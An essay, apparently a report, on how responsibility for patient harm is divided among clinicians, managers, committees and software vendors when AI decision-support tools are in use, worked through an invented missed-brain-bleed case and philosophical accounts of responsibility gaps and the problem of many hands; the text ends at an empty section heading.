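# Responsibility gaps in clinical teams that use AI, and the problem of many hands

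## A missed brain bleed, and what it means to be responsible for it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a patient. When a patient is harmed after a clinician has used it, people look for someone to blame, or at least someone who can explain what happened, and they may find no one. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm seems to call for someone to be blamed or to answer for it, but no one meets the conditions for either. Some of them argue that software that learns from data creates such gaps, because nobody can fully foresee or control what it will do. The problem of many hands is a separate difficulty, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Whether hospitals face either problem depends a good deal on what "responsible"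 means, which a worked example helps to clarify.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a man of 58 comes to an emergency department with a headache two days after a fall. The hospital runs every head CT scan (a stack of X-ray slices through the skull) through software that checks for bleeding and moves flagged scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. The man's scan shows a thin layer of blood along the falx, the fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, but the software does not flag it. The radiologist on duty opens the scan in its turn, sees nothing wrong and reports no bleeding. The man goes home. The bleed grows overnight, and he survives with a paralysed right side and little speech.

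Several people contributed to that result. The developer chose the scans used to train the software, and few of them showed thin bleeds of this kind. The vendor shipped an update that made faint bleeds slightly harder to detect. A hospital committee set a high alert threshold, the score above which the software flags a scan, because radiologists had complained about false alarms. A manager set a reading quota that left about five minutes for each head scan, and the radiologist missed the bleed.

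These details have counterparts in real hospitals. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026), a commercial program missed 53 bleeds in a set of 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva. Of those, 19 were fresh bleeds 2 to 5 millimetres thick, mostly along the falx or the similar fold beneath the back of the brain. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) lists managing version updates and "alert fatigue" among the problems hospitals have had with such products. As for the quota, *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that radiologists took a median of just under seven minutes on a head scan with no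 bleed and no flag.

### What the software gets wrong in 1,000 scans

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 scans at the invented hospital show a bleed. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the scans that contain a bleed, and a specificity of 97%, so it leaves unflagged 97% of the scans that do not. The counts follow directly:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 27 | 29 | 56 |
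| No flag | 3 | 941 | 944 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 56 flags, 29 are wrong, a false discovery rate of about 52%. Of the 944 clear results, 3 are wrong, a false omission rate of about 0.3%. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan therefore has a slightly less than even chance of finding blood. For an unflagged scan, the chance is about 1 in 315, down from 3 in 100 before the software ran.

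Both rates depend on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned as well as on the software, so rates measured at one hospital may not apply at another. If 150 scans in 1,000 showed a bleed, the same program would raise 135 true flags and about 26 false ones. Only 16% of flags would be wrong, but the false omission rate would rise to 1.8%.

The invented figures are, if anything, better than the software's published results. Alhasan and colleagues pooled studies of commercial products and found a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%. At that specificity, the example would have about 48 false flags instead of 29. Results were worse at the remote-reading service that Del Gaizo and colleagues studied. Across 61,704 scans, of which 2.7% showed a bleed, sensitivity was 75.6% and about 79% of flags were wrong. Radiologists also spent about a minute longer on a falsely flagged scan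 than on an unflagged scan with no bleed. At that rate, the 29 false flags in the example would add about half an hour of reading time.

The invented committee was trying to reduce that burden. *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm* reports results for one bleed-detecting model at two thresholds. The model's specificity ranged from 73% to 90% across types of bleed at the more sensitive threshold, and from 85% to 96% at the balanced one. The committee could have chosen a lower threshold, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 90%. The software would then have missed about one bleed in 1,000 scans instead of three, but raised 97 false flags instead of 29, so neither choice is obviously negligent.

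The radiologist may not catch the three bleeds that the software misses. In the Geneva data, trainee radiologists who read the scans without seeing the software's results missed 12 of 331 bleeds. The software missed 16% of all the bleeds, so if its errors were unrelated to the trainees', it should have missed about two of those 12, but it missed six. Six cases are too few to be strong evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that the software and radiologists tend to miss the same faint bleeds.

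### Kinds of responsibility

Everyone in the case is causally responsible, because their conduct contributed to the injury, but this does not establish that anyone is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it.

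*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes a morally responsible person as a rightful candidate for praise or blame, reward or punishment, whether or not they receive any of these. The chapter gives the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she caused the resulting deaths but is not morally responsible for them. She is also morally responsible if she dropped the tube to kill her colleagues.

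Legal responsibility is what the law assigns to a person or firm. The part that matters most to an injured patient is liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, which can exist with or without moral fault. A hospital may have to pay for the mistake of a radiologist it employs even if its directors did nothing wrong. Conversely, a manager might know that a quota is unsafe, and be seriously at fault, without any patient having a claim against that manager personally.

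Professional responsibility comes from the duties of a role, which licensing boards and hospital review panels enforce. A board could examine the radiologist's reading of the scan even if the man had recovered completely. The developer's engineers usually have no comparable body overseeing them, so the radiologist is the easiest person in the case to hold to account.

Within the moral and professional kinds, people who ask "who is responsible?" may want quite different things. They may want to know who is blameworthy, that is, who is a fitting target of blame because of a fault. They may be after answerability: who can properly be asked to explain and justify a decision? The head of the committee is answerable for the threshold even if the threshold was reasonable, and a good explanation would be a complete answer. (Philosophers do not agree on this word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy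 notes, David Shoemaker reserves it for responses to a person's evaluative judgements, while others use it more broadly.)

Accountability requires more than answerability. Someone is accountable when they must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The vendor's chief engineer may be able to explain the update, but is not accountable to anyone for it if the contract gives the hospital no right to demand an explanation and no regulator asks for one.

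Finally, forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well, rather than blame for what went badly. After the injury, someone ought to find out whether the update has lowered detection across the hospital, and that duty may fall on a person who had no part in the case. Philosophers also call some accounts of responsibility forward-looking, such as those of Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, but these accounts justify blame by its good effects on future conduct.

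### Control, knowledge and the radiologist

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what happened if and only if they meet two conditions. The control condition is that the person could have influenced what happened. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, what might happen.

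The radiologist had some control. She could have enlarged the image, looked for longer or asked a colleague. According to an influential theory from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the control needed for responsibility depends on whether a person acts from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Her reading of the scan probably meets this test, since she would presumably have looked again had the referral mentioned a hard blow to the head. But she had no say over the training data, the update or the threshold, and because of the quota, spending longer on one scan left less time for others. If control comes in degrees, these limits reduced hers but did not remove it.

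Whether she knew enough to be responsible is a harder question. She knew that she was signing a report, that a missed bleed can disable a patient and that she could have looked for longer, but she did not know that this scan contained a bleed, and so did not know that the man she was sending home needed treatment. Ignorance often excuses people, though not when they are at fault for being ignorant.

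Her ignorance might be her fault if it came from an earlier choice, such as skipping a training session on the thin bleeds that the software tends to miss. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and others argue that this moves the question back a step without answering it, because she would be to blame for skipping the session only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance of that came from a still earlier fault. If they are right, a great many people are blameless, including most who skip a session because they expect it to be dull.

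Other philosophers don't think blame requires awareness. They hold that a person can be directly to blame for an unwitting mistake if she should and could have known better, given the evidence, her opportunity to take it in and her abilities. George Sher's example is a mother who leaves the dog in a hot car and forgets it while she sorts out a long quarrel at her children's school. She bears the dog no ill will, but most people still blame her. The missed bleed looks similar, because the blood was visible on the scan and it was the doctor's job to find it.

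Some defenders of this view would judge whether she could have found the bleed by her past performance, others by how she would do across a range of similar scans. The trainees in Geneva found 96.4% of all bleeds, so the ability is common among people with less training than hers. Neil Levy objects that people don't notice things at will. On his view, whether the ability works on a given occasion depends partly on chance, so she could not reasonably be expected to find the bleed. A reader who finds 96 bleeds in 100 will miss four, however conscientious she is. Others reply that vigilance is a capacity that gives people control over what they notice.

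The "should and could have known" test seems to suit a hospital better, because colleagues can reread the scan and say whether a competent reader would have seen the blood. But the judgement of what she should have known depends partly on other people's decisions, before anyone asks whether those people were at fault. Her opportunity to take in the evidence depended on the quota. How much reason she had to look hard depended on whether the software flagged the scan, and so on the threshold and the update. If it had raised a flag and she had dismissed it, the chance of a bleed, on the figures above, would have been 48% rather than 0.3%, and a quick glance would have been much harder to excuse.

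### The roles clinical AI plays

How far a clinician meets the two conditions also depends on the job the software does. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which reached 1,692 US physicians in January and February, 72% of those who answered the question named at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Only 17% reported using it to assist diagnosis. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives the share of physicians who use AI as 81%, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offers.

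In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 88 of them on diagnostic interpretation. In some of these arrangements, the software is a second reader that checks a scan alongside the radiologist. She can form her own view before comparing it with the software's, so she keeps most of her control. In Geneva, software in this role could have alerted the trainees to six of their twelve misses.

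The triage software in the invented case sets the order in which a radiologist sees scans. She still reads every scan, but an unflagged patient waits longer, and the missing flag may influence how she reads the scan. Some hospitals use a different kind of software, which calculates a risk score from patients' electronic records and alerts staff to possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A nurse who gets such an alert has no image to inspect and must weigh the score against the patient's condition.

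Language-model advisers answer questions or draft documents in ordinary prose. The most common uses of AI in the American Medical Association survey were of this kind, although the survey does not sort tools by technique. It found that 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. A wrong dose in fluent prose looks the same as a correct one, so the physician who signs the document has to know the correct dose already or look it up.

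The most autonomous systems are agents, which carry out steps themselves with little review. In the closest arrangement to this that Strong and colleagues describe, software handles a stream of cases and passes selected ones to a human expert. If the invented hospital worked that way and let the software close every unflagged scan, 944 of every 1,000 scans would never reach a radiologist, and three of those 944 would show a bleed. No radiologist could have known about those three patients or helped them, but the committee that approved the arrangement would have known to expect about three missed bleeds in every 1,000 scans, without knowing which patients would have them.

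## The problem of many hands, from government offices to hospitals

People struggled to blame individuals for the work of large organisations long before hospitals bought AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he was writing about government officials and the policies they make together.

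### Thompson's argument about public officials

Max Weber defended the familiar view that whoever stands highest in the chain of authority should take the blame, but Thompson thought it distorted the notion of responsibility. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, he objected that superiors have only imperfect control over the people below them. He also observed that politicians are suspiciously willing to "accept full responsibility", because doing so tends to end the inquiry with little harm to themselves. If a hospital's chief executive publicly apologises for the missed brain bleed, people may be less likely to ask about the alert threshold.

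Blaming only the organisation fails to distinguish an official who fought a bad policy from one who pushed it through, so either everyone is equally guilty or everyone is excused. Many philosophers who favour this approach have tried to show that an organisation can be a moral agent. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, doubts that this question matters much, because a court can fine a company whether or not it is a moral agent, and either way individuals bear the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. He accepts sanctions against organisations as long as they do not replace the search for responsible individuals.

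Thompson proposes judging officials one at a time. An official is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions were a cause of it, and if she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These criteria resemble the control and knowledge conditions, and the main difficulty is deciding which excuses to accept. An official may say that if she hadn't done it, someone else would have. In a large office this is often true, but if it excuses one official it excuses all the others, and then no one is responsible. Ignorance excuses less than officials tend to claim. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake that she did not foresee, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, the manager who allowed five minutes for each head scan cannot excuse himself by saying he didn't know this patient's bleed would be missed.

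Thompson concedes that judging individuals has a limit. After an oil spill or a banking collapse, investigators may identify everyone who made a mistake and still find that the damage is out of proportion to their combined mistakes. He therefore proposes that organisations appoint particular people to watch for structural defects and correct them, so that it is clear whom to blame if the defects persist. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because inside knowledge usually comes from friendly colleagues.

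Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more strictly in a 2015 book. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that it occurs when a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. In Thompson's account, by contrast, the officials may each be partly to blame but hard to identify. The book describes a version of the problem for each of five senses of responsibility, including blameworthiness, accountability and liability.

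According to the book, in a passage that Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* quotes, a group can be responsible when its members are not, because the group can meet the knowledge condition even if no member does. Suppose that in the invented hospital, only the vendor knows the update has made faint bleeds harder to detect, only the committee knows how high the threshold is, and only the manager knows how little time the radiologists have. None of them can foresee that faint bleeds will go unnoticed at every stage, but anyone who had all three facts could. Each might still be at fault for not asking the others.

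### Four barriers, and the Therac-25

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, she was concerned more with accountability than with who must pay compensation. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, software "bugs", the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, applies them to one of the best-known software failures in medicine.

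The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, counted six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had moved most of the safety checks into software and removed the hardware interlocks that would have stopped a dangerous beam.

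Computing Cases, a teaching site, lists many people who were involved, including operators, medical physicists, doctors, engineers, salespeople, managers and government regulators. An operator typed in each treatment but had no part in the decision to rely on software for safety.

Bugs become a barrier to accountability when people treat them as unavoidable and expect no one to answer for them. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the physicist Fritz Hager worked out that an operator who corrected a mistyped setting quickly enough could leave the Therac-25 set up for the wrong beam. Programmers do make errors of this sort. But Leveson and Turner also found that the manufacturer had not followed proper software engineering practice, and a manufacturer can be asked to explain that even if bugs in general are inevitable.

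Nissenbaum's scapegoat barrier arises when people blame the computer and look no further. Events at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, do not fit this very well, because people suspected the computer too little. A woman treated there in December 1985 developed reddened skin in parallel stripes on her hip, three months after the manufacturer had modified the machine in response to an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Leveson and Turner report that no one acknowledged a malfunction until later accidents had been understood.

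Nissenbaum uses "ownership without liability" to describe software companies that keep the rights to a program while disclaiming responsibility for its faults. The Therac-25 is a weaker example because its software came as part of a machine, and regulators could pursue the machine's maker. Vendors that license software to hospitals as a separate product fit her description more closely.

### "No blame" and its critics

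Mary Dixon-Woods and Peter Pronovost argued in 2016 that patient safety had improved so little partly because no one acts for the healthcare sector as a whole. Airlines investigate accidents together and agree on common standards, while hospitals mostly investigate their own accidents, often with staff who have little training in it, and don't share what they learn. Even successful local projects can create risks elsewhere. If one hospital puts red labels on syringes of muscle relaxant, its operating rooms may become safer, but a doctor who gets used to the labels and then moves to a hospital without them may pick up the wrong syringe. No single hospital can make device manufacturers build equipment that works together. Dixon-Woods and Pronovost wanted cooperation across the sector, backed by legal authority in dealing with manufacturers, and they doubted that Thompson's search for responsible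 individuals would do much for patient safety.

The patient safety movement of the late 1990s argued that most errors in hospitals come from badly designed systems, and that hospitals should redesign those systems rather than blame individuals. A popular version of this view was James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. A practical argument against blame was that staff who expect punishment will hide their mistakes.

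By 2009 some leaders of the movement thought that this had gone too far. AHRQ PSNet's *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2011) summarises an article in which Robert Wachter and Pronovost took the example of doctors who do not clean their hands. They proposed penalties for repeated failures, mostly suspending the doctor's right to treat patients at the hospital. Pronovost's two positions are compatible, because doctors know the rule on hand cleaning and can follow it, but no doctor can reform the market in medical devices.

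If Neil Levy is right that people don't notice things at will, a missed bleed is less like poor hand hygiene than it seems. Many hospitals now aim for a "just culture", which tries to distinguish such cases. One widely used scheme recommends consoling staff who make a human error, coaching those who drift into risky habits and punishing the reckless. Under this scheme, the hospital would probably console the radiologist, which seems right. But the scheme starts with the person nearest the injury and gives the hospital no particular reason to examine the manager's quota.

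Thompson similarly criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its report deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that naming culprits would have destroyed the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons for this, but argues that an account that leaves out individuals is of little help to the people who will make such decisions next.

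### Five hospitals

In *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, Aveling, Parker and Dixon‐Woods (2015) tested these ideas against what happens on the wards. They drew on two research projects in five large teaching hospitals, three in England and two in low-income African countries. Researchers interviewed 126 people, from nurses to senior managers, and spent 664 hours watching clinical work and meetings. Aveling and colleagues used Thompson's criteria to structure the analysis and revised their framework as the evidence came in.

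The person closest to a bad outcome was rarely the only one responsible, but their contribution was rarely negligible, so Thompson's causal test ruled out almost nobody. His condition about ignorance was harder to apply, because staff often did not know what standard they were supposed to meet. The African hospitals lacked many written protocols, while the English ones had so many, and changed them so often, that staff said they could not keep up.

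Some failures were clearly personal. At a meeting in one African hospital about twin babies who had died of sepsis, the senior doctor declined to blame the system, because the doctor on duty had not turned up for the Sunday ward round. More often, personal and organisational causes were mixed. A junior doctor who had delayed a very sick baby's antibiotics for hours said the drugs were out of stock, but a senior colleague found them nearby within minutes. The junior doctor had hardly looked, but supplies at his hospital ran out so often that people had stopped expecting to find anything.

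The study offers evidence for both sides of the "no blame" dispute. Where no one had the authority to insist on standards, they slipped, and one African hospital abandoned its surgical safety checklist altogether. But harsh treatment also did damage. Trainees in the African hospitals feared humiliation and corrupt prosecutions, and their entries in patients' records were sometimes false. This seriously hinders attempts to trace responsibility afterwards, because a false record hides the organisation's faults as well as the trainee's.

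The evidence is limited because the researchers spent 252 hours at one English hospital but only 38 and 66 at the other two, and five hospitals are too few to show how common these patterns are. Aveling and colleagues conclude that individuals and systems shape each other, so a hospital cannot sensibly divide responsibility between them as if they were separate. This is a persuasive description, but it is less helpful to a review panel that has to decide how much of the blame for a delayed antibiotic belongs to one junior doctor.

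### Gap and diffusion defined

Computer scientists have tried to make the problem exact. In Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, several agents each act once, in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. A formula, γ, is true if the outcome is acceptable and false if it is not. An agent is responsible for an unacceptable outcome if, given the earlier agents' choices, she had some action that would have guaranteed an acceptable one, whatever the later agents did. If vᵢ stands for the choice of agent i, and there are n agents, the second part of this is written

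∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

which reads "there is a choice for agent i such that, for every choice by the agents after i, γ is true".

A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can lead to a bad outcome for which no agent is responsible, and diffusion of responsibility if it can lead to one for which two or more agents are responsible. Jiang and Naumov illustrate diffusion with two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute it. If both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, and each can blame the other. In their example of a gap, a prisoner on death row will be spared only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have ensured that the prisoner was spared by agreeing, since the governor might still have refused, so neither is responsible.

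This is a narrower idea of responsibility than the one philosophers use. It depends on a demanding kind of control, not on whether an agent was careless or should have known better. Even so, Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion is, in general, at least as hard as problems for which most computer scientists expect no fast method, although a procedure with three people is small enough to check by hand.

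### Three readers who all miss

Suppose that three radiologists read a scan in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and the hospital treats the patient if at least two of them report a bleed. The scan shows a bleed and all three miss it. If any one of them had reported it, she would have lost the vote by two to one and the patient would still have gone home. There are four ways for the vote to go wrong:

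| First reader | Second reader | Third reader | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | Misses | Misses | No one |
| Misses | Misses | Reports bleed | No one |
| Misses | Reports bleed | Misses | Third reader |
| Reports bleed | Misses | Misses | Second and third readers |

The top two rows are gaps and the bottom row is diffusion. In the second row, the third reader saw the blood, so a correct report from the second reader would have led to treatment. But the second reader could not have been sure of that at the time, and so is not responsible. A unanimous mistake also leaves fewer people responsible than a divided one can. If the radiologists read the scan without seeing each other's reports, none of them can guarantee treatment, and all four rows are gaps.

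Thompson would not accept that the three readers bear no responsibility. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Each reader's miss would have been decisive if one of the other two had seen the blood, so all three meet his causal test. The remaining question is whether each of them should have seen it.

*Being implicated*, a philosophy paper from 2021, describes a similar case. A man lies trapped under a beam that two people could lift, and three passers-by, unaware of one another, each hear him and walk on. None of them could have saved him alone, but it still seems fitting to be indignant with all three over his death. The readers differ in that they were trying to help, so their fault, if any, is inattention rather than indifference. But the vote doesn't excuse them, because each signed a wrong report and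 can be asked to explain it. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue more generally that philosophers have been too quick to announce shortfalls in individual responsibility. In this example, there is a shortfall only if responsibility requires that one person could have guaranteed a good result.

### Scans that no one reads

Under the arrangement in which the software closes every unflagged scan, it closes 944 of every 1,000 scans, and three of those 944 show a bleed. No radiologist decides anything about those three, so the decision that matters is the committee's decision to adopt the rule.

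Whether the committee is responsible under Jiang and Naumov's definition depends on how one describes the bad outcome. If the outcome is that no person looked at a scan showing a bleed, the committee is the only responsible party, because it could have prevented this by rejecting the rule, assuming that radiologists read every scan they are sent. If the outcome is that a patient went home with an untreated bleed, there is a responsibility gap, because a radiologist might have missed the bleed even if the committee had rejected the rule. Following Thompson's advice to describe outcomes as specifically as possible can therefore affect whether anyone counts as responsible.

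The committee could also have estimated in advance how many more bleeds the rule would cause radiologists to miss. The trainees in Geneva found 47 of the 53 bleeds that the software there missed. At that rate, radiologists reading the closed scans would find about 2.7 of the three bleeds. At five minutes a scan, the rule saves them about 79 hours, or roughly 30 hours for each additional missed bleed. That exchange might be defensible if the time went to patients in greater danger, but the committee at least has to make that case.

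If the committee decides by majority vote, however, it has the same problem as the three readers. When the vote is unanimous, every member can truthfully say that the rule would have passed without her. Thompson's remedy would be to name one person, before the software is switched on, who must monitor the closed scans and has the power to suspend the rule. Some hospitals might record this assignment in a responsibility map, a written list of who answers for what.

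The problem of many hands can arise even when software is predictable. The rules for counting votes are fixed, and so is a rule that closes every scan below a certain score. The Therac-25's program did not learn from data either, and its fault at Tyler could be reproduced once Hager knew which keystrokes to try. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that learning systems leave no one responsible because their makers and operators cannot foresee how they will behave. That could be a problem even for a developer who worked alone. Even if a hospital could predict exactly which bleeds its software would miss, it would still have to decide whether the vendor, the committee or the manager should answer for the misses.

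## The argument that learning systems leave no one responsible

Philosophers who worry about responsibility for AI usually start from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for what it does, because she knew from the manual what to expect and so had control. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, he can blame its manufacturer.

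Sometimes neither of them is responsible. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, Matthias thinks that no one is responsible and society simply bears the cost. So he does not claim that every harm must have a culprit. His worry is that machines that learn will make such cases common. The argument runs roughly as follows:

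1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict what it will do.
3. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.
4. So neither of them has enough control over it.
5. So neither of them is responsible for what it does as a result of its learning.

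Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, and works only if that premise is read strictly. In a footnote, Matthias considers the statistic that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He replies that this doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. Control must therefore mean being able to predict the particular case. But people are often responsible for risks that they can predict only as rates. A drunk driver who hits someone is responsible, even though he couldn't predict whether he would hit anyone. If knowing the rate were enough for control, the argument would fail for any software whose maker can measure how often it goes wrong.

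Matthias's own medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, doesn't obviously depend on learning in use. It is intended for places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and Matthias holds that the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms because he did the best he could. He is defending a reasonable trade-off, as the invented hospital's committee might defend its alert threshold. Matthias also rejects the idea that an expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the machine if experts were available. Hospitals have since found uses for software alongside experts. In the invented case, a radiologist reads every scan and the software only sorts the queue.

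### Locked software, updates and language models

Matthias describes a gradual loss of control as programming methods changed. A programmer can read every line of an ordinary program. Nobody can read a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and tell what it has learned, but people can still test the finished network. If a system keeps learning in use, people can learn little even from tests, because the system may have changed by the next day.

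Some developers lock medical software before release, so that it stops learning and always gives the same result for the same scan. They can then test it on thousands of scans and publish how often it misses thin bleeds. They cannot predict which patients it will fail, but this is also true of the makers of a blood test. Matthias's third premise does not apply to locked software, so anyone who thinks such software creates a responsibility gap has to argue from its opacity instead.

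A vendor's update changes how its software behaves after release, but people decide to make that change. The vendor in the invented case could have compared the old and new versions on the same set of faint bleeds. The radiologist could not have predicted the effect of an update that nobody told her about. Her ignorance would then come from someone's failure to pass on information, which is a familiar kind of fault.

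Matthias's argument only partly fits a general language model. The model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn in quite the way Matthias had in mind. But no set of tests can cover everything doctors might ask it, and its reply may change with small differences in wording or even when the same question is repeated. A vendor that uses another company's model to build a tool for writing discharge letters may also find that the company has changed the model. The argument therefore applies more strongly here than to a locked bleed detector, although the vendor could still measure how often the tool gets a dose wrong in a typical letter.

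### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out those who might be held responsible. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned enough from experience to make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander is not to blame if the machine really chose its own target. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using such weapons is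 unethical.

In a clinical version of the argument, the developer warned hospitals that the software misses some thin bleeds but could not have known that it would miss this one. The clinician did not choose what the software would flag and could not see how it reached its result. The software cannot suffer, so switching it off does not punish it. It would follow that no one can fairly be blamed.

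This version is weaker than Sparrow's original. Sparrow excuses the programmers only if they were not negligent, and a developer who trained a bleed detector on very few thin bleeds would have to defend that choice. Also, the commander's closest counterpart is the committee that put the software into use, rather than the radiologist. Sparrow's commander escapes blame because the weapon acts on its own ends. If the weapon were merely unpredictable, Sparrow says, using it might be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. A bleed detector is unpredictable but has no ends of its own, so on Sparrow's reasoning the committee remains responsible for deploying it.

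The radiologist has more in common with a fighter pilot whom Sparrow mentions in passing. The pilot's computer turns radar data into icons for friends and enemies, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible for an attack if the computer was wrong. A nurse who acts on a sepsis score is in much the same position. The radiologist is better placed than either to catch an error, because she can look at the scan itself.

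Medicine has no rule that someone must be responsible for every death, since patients sometimes die of drug reactions that nobody could have foreseen. But part of Sparrow's reason for the military rule also applies in medicine. He thinks relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted as they did, and the family of a man paralysed by a missed bleed could reasonably ask for the same.

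### Danaher's retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. He cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. People will then want a punishment that no one deserves, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. He thinks compensation is an easier problem, because the law can make a company pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay.

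One objection is that if no one deserves punishment, no one is escaping it, so there is no gap. Danaher accepts that a strict believer in retribution could say this, but he worries about what people might do when they cannot satisfy the wish to punish. They might pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that finds no one guilty. He also sees an opportunity for people who want societies to punish less.

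Danaher's argument is about robots that can do a good deal without human input, and triage software does very little without it. He also holds that retribution is fitting only for intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which excludes ordinary careless mistakes. Unless the manager in the invented case knew that his quota was dangerous, probably no one there meets that standard. The same is true of many medical errors that involve no software, so by this standard patients and their families have always faced retribution gaps. AI may widen these gaps because large teams build the systems and each member has little control over the result. In the invented case, the radiologist's name is on the report, but the family would probably never learn the names of the engineers.

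### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Danaher are both concerned with blame, and Matthias also with legal liability. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that blame is only part of the problem and distinguish four gaps. The example of the doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis is theirs, and the other clinical examples below are invented.

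| Gap | What is missing | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a harm | A missed bleed disables a man, and no one person could have predicted or prevented it |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to a forum such as a parliament | A health service ranks its waiting list with a private company's software and cannot explain the ranking |
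| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | An engineer works on making triage faster and never asks which patients will wait longer |

What they call moral accountability is close to answerability. A hospital could close the moral accountability gap and still have the first gap, because a doctor may be able to explain why the software made a mistake even when no one deserves blame for it.

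Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning is the only cause of responsibility gaps. The problem of many hands can produce a culpability gap, and a company may refuse to explain its software because the details are a trade secret. The obstacle is then legal rather than technical, because someone could explain the software. They favour designing systems for meaningful human control, which roughly means that a system responds to relevant human reasons and that people can trace what it does to someone who understands it.

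The active responsibility gap differs from the other three. The engineer in the example has a duty and neglects it. Her attitude may be common in her industry and may well lead to harm, but she is still responsible for the failure. In the other cases, the complaint is that no one is in a position to take the blame or give an explanation.

### A tumour board and a radiologist who defers

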